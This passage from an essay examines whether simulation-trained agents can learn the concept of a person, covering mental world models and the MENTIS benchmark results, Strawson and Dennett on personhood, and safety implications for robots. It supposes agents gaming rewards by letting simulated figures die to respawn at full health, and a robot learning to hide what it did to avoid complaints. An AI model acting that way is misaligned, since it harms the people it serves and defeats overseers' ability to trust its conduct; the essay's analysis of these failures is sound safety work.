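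All these systems only observe. An agent that acts among others has a reason to model them only if that earns it more reward. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had such a reason, since hiders scored only while no seeker could see them. But a hider could do well by keeping a box between itself and each seeker, without representing what the seeker saw or wanted. Researchers could test this by adding blind seekers that reveal their blindness by bumping into things, and checking whether hiders stop hiding from them, as a hider that understood seeing would.

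Gandhi and colleagues also mention an approach by Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in which an agent uses its own decision-making network to find which goal would explain another player's moves. This is closer to taking the other player's perspective, but the designers built that step into the agent. *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models* (2025) applies perspective shifting to robots that move among people. It notes that world models in reinforcement learning often assume that the whole state is visible, whereas a robot has to predict people's behavior from incomplete information.

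### Adding minds to a world model

In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) argue that existing world models treat people as another kind of moving object. In their example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away. A model that tracks only the mug predicts that she will go to the cabinet, while a model that also tracks her belief predicts that she will look where she left it. The term "mental world model" is older, and *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) credits its formal definition to Fung and colleagues.

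Fei and Zhao split the state of the world into a physical part and a mental part, which includes everyone's beliefs, goals, emotions and relationships. They split each action in the same way. If Alice lays a newspaper over a folder and tells Bob not to worry, the physical part of her action is the movement and the sound, and the mental part is the attempt to reassure him. The probability of the next mental state is

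$$P\left(s^{\text{ment}}_{t+1} \mid s^{\text{phy}}_t,\, s^{\text{ment}}_t,\, a^{\text{phy}}_t,\, a^{\text{ment}}_t\right).$$

Whether Bob feels reassured or becomes suspicious depends on what he can see and what he already believed, and on what Alice does and means.

The researchers tested this with eight language models and 448 short stories, most in text and the rest in pictures or video. For each story, the model had to choose a character's most likely next action from six options. In their system, MENTIS, a language model writes out the current state, works out what the character can perceive, then simulates and scores the result of each option. The system needs no extra training. The table gives the average score across the eight models, on a measure similar to accuracy.

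| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 63.3 |
| Majority vote of six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental part | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical part | 71.4 |
| MENTIS | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Compared with answering directly, writing out people's mental states raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 26 points on stories about relations between people and by 14 points on stories about objects and resources. This fits the idea that the method helps most where those states determine what happens.

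Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit mental modelling is necessary for predicting human decisions, but their results support only the weaker claim that it helps. MENTIS without its mental part did slightly worse than language models that voted over six answers, so removing that part also damages a system designed to rely on it. The experiment also provides little evidence about agents trained in simulation. Its language models, like those in the Animal-AI arena, had already learned the relevant concepts from human writing, and the researchers told them which mental variables to fill in.

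### What a person is beyond an agent

If the woman behind the wall is unconscious, she pursues no goal and moves only when something moves her. Judged by the cues that BIB and AGENT rely on, she is an object. A robot with the concept of an agent but not of a person would no longer recognize what matters about her when she most needed help.

In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described a person as a single thing to which two kinds of description apply. The first kind, such as "weighs 60 kilograms" or "is in the kitchen", also applies to material objects, while the second, such as "is in pain" or "remembers a friend", ascribes consciousness. Strawson argued that the concept of a person is basic, so people do not arrive at it by first thinking of a body and then adding a mind. He also argued that nobody could ascribe experiences to themselves without being able to ascribe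 them to others, and that other people's behaviour provides adequate grounds for ascribing experiences to them.

An artificial agent would therefore have to represent the thing that weighs 60 kilograms and the thing that can be in pain as the same woman. If it kept separate records of her body and of a set of goals, it could represent a shelf landing on the body without representing harm to her.

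In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Daniel Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. A chess computer is one example. A person must also be able to treat others this way in return, communicate in language, and be conscious of itself in a way that allows it to question its own desires. Dennett doubted that meeting these conditions is enough, because he thought that calling something a person is partly a moral judgement.

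His conditions are easier to test for than Strawson's, but they are a poor guide to whom a robot should protect. A newborn baby cannot talk or question its desires, yet people still care about its suffering. For safety, the more important concept is the subject, someone who has experiences and interests and remains the same individual over time.

People's interests can continue while they are not acting on them. If someone burns a sleeping man's letters, the man loses something he cares about, although his behaviour does not change and he may never find out. Identity also matters. A robot that promises on Monday to bring a patient her medicine does not keep the promise by bringing it to a different patient on Tuesday. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) treats this partly as an engineering problem, and describes how a system could use a person's way of walking, or a registration, to link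 observations from different encounters and then update its account of that person as they change.

### What a simulator can teach about persons

The people in a simulator are usually scripted figures. The game engine stores each figure's position and movements, and perhaps a number for its health. Suppose designers reward an agent for the figures' average health at the end of an episode. Suppose also that a figure whose health reaches zero reappears a few seconds later with full health. If an injured figure has 40 points out of 100, first aid would raise its health to 60, but letting it die would raise it to 100. The agent gets the most reward by withholding first aid or killing the figure.

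Designers can stop figures from reappearing and penalise each injury when it happens, which would give the agent good reason to prevent injuries. But the agent would still be learning about a penalty that the designers chose. If they forgot to include fear, humiliation or a burnt letter, nothing in the simulator would correct the omission, because a scripted figure has no experiences or interests. Value equivalence lets an agent leave out facts that do not affect its reward, but facts about a figure's experiences and interests are missing from the simulated world itself.

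Agents that train together are more promising. Each has its own rewards, so things can go well or badly for it, at least in the thin sense that its total reward rises or falls. An agent that used its own network to interpret others might learn to represent another player's loss as something like its own. If the players also modelled one another, they would come close to meeting Dennett's requirement of reciprocity, even without language. It is an open question whether they would have any experience for Strawson's second kind of description to ascribe, and training for reward does not settle it.

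Agents trained in simulation could plausibly learn that certain bodies move by themselves, pursue goals, act on what they have seen, and remember who cooperated last time. Designers could encourage agents to learn each of these facts by making reward depend on it. For example, two players who look identical could pass behind a wall when only one of them owes the agent a favour. The agent would then have to keep track of which was which.

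An agent can learn what others want without learning to care about it. In hide-and-seek, whatever one team gained the other lost, so an agent that understood its opponents' interests would have learned to work against them. Each training episode also usually ends after a fixed time, and the next starts afresh. Nothing that happens to a player after the episode ends can affect the reward, so the agent has no reason to represent interests that extend beyond that point.

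### Learning the rest from real people

One reply is that simulation only needs to provide a foundation. A robot that already expects bodies to persist and pursue goals could then work among real people, who flinch, complain, remember last week and explain what upsets them. If Strawson is right that behaviour is adequate grounds for ascribing experience, the robot would have the same kind of grounds that people have. It would also learn from conversation about interests that people's movements don't show.

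This is a good reply to the claim that an agent trained in a simulator could never acquire the concept, but it gives less assurance that the agent would acquire it. According to the 2025 replication, ToMnet's method can need millions of training trajectories. A robot could not have that many encounters with real people, and some of the most informative encounters would be ones in which it hurt someone. Recordings and written accounts could supply many more examples, but the robot would then be learning partly from human language rather than only from its own experience.

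People's reactions are also imperfect evidence of their interests. As with any reward based on approval, a penalty for complaints could teach the robot to hide what it has done. The unconscious woman does not complain, so only someone who already knows that she matters can give the robot feedback about her.

The order of training is also a problem, because by the time the robot meets real people, it will already have goals that it learned among figures that could not be harmed. Better knowledge of people might improve its predictions without changing those goals, just as the maze-solving network represented the cheese but often went to the corner. The later training would therefore have to change the robot's goals as well as its knowledge.

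Researchers could test the result with someone who cannot react. They would train the robot among people who move and speak, then have an actor lie motionless behind a low wall. If the robot walked past, it might have learned to respond only to movement and complaints. If it went to help, it might just have learned to approach human shapes on the floor. In the control task, the robot would therefore watch someone carry in a shop mannequin, which would then be placed in the same position as the actor.
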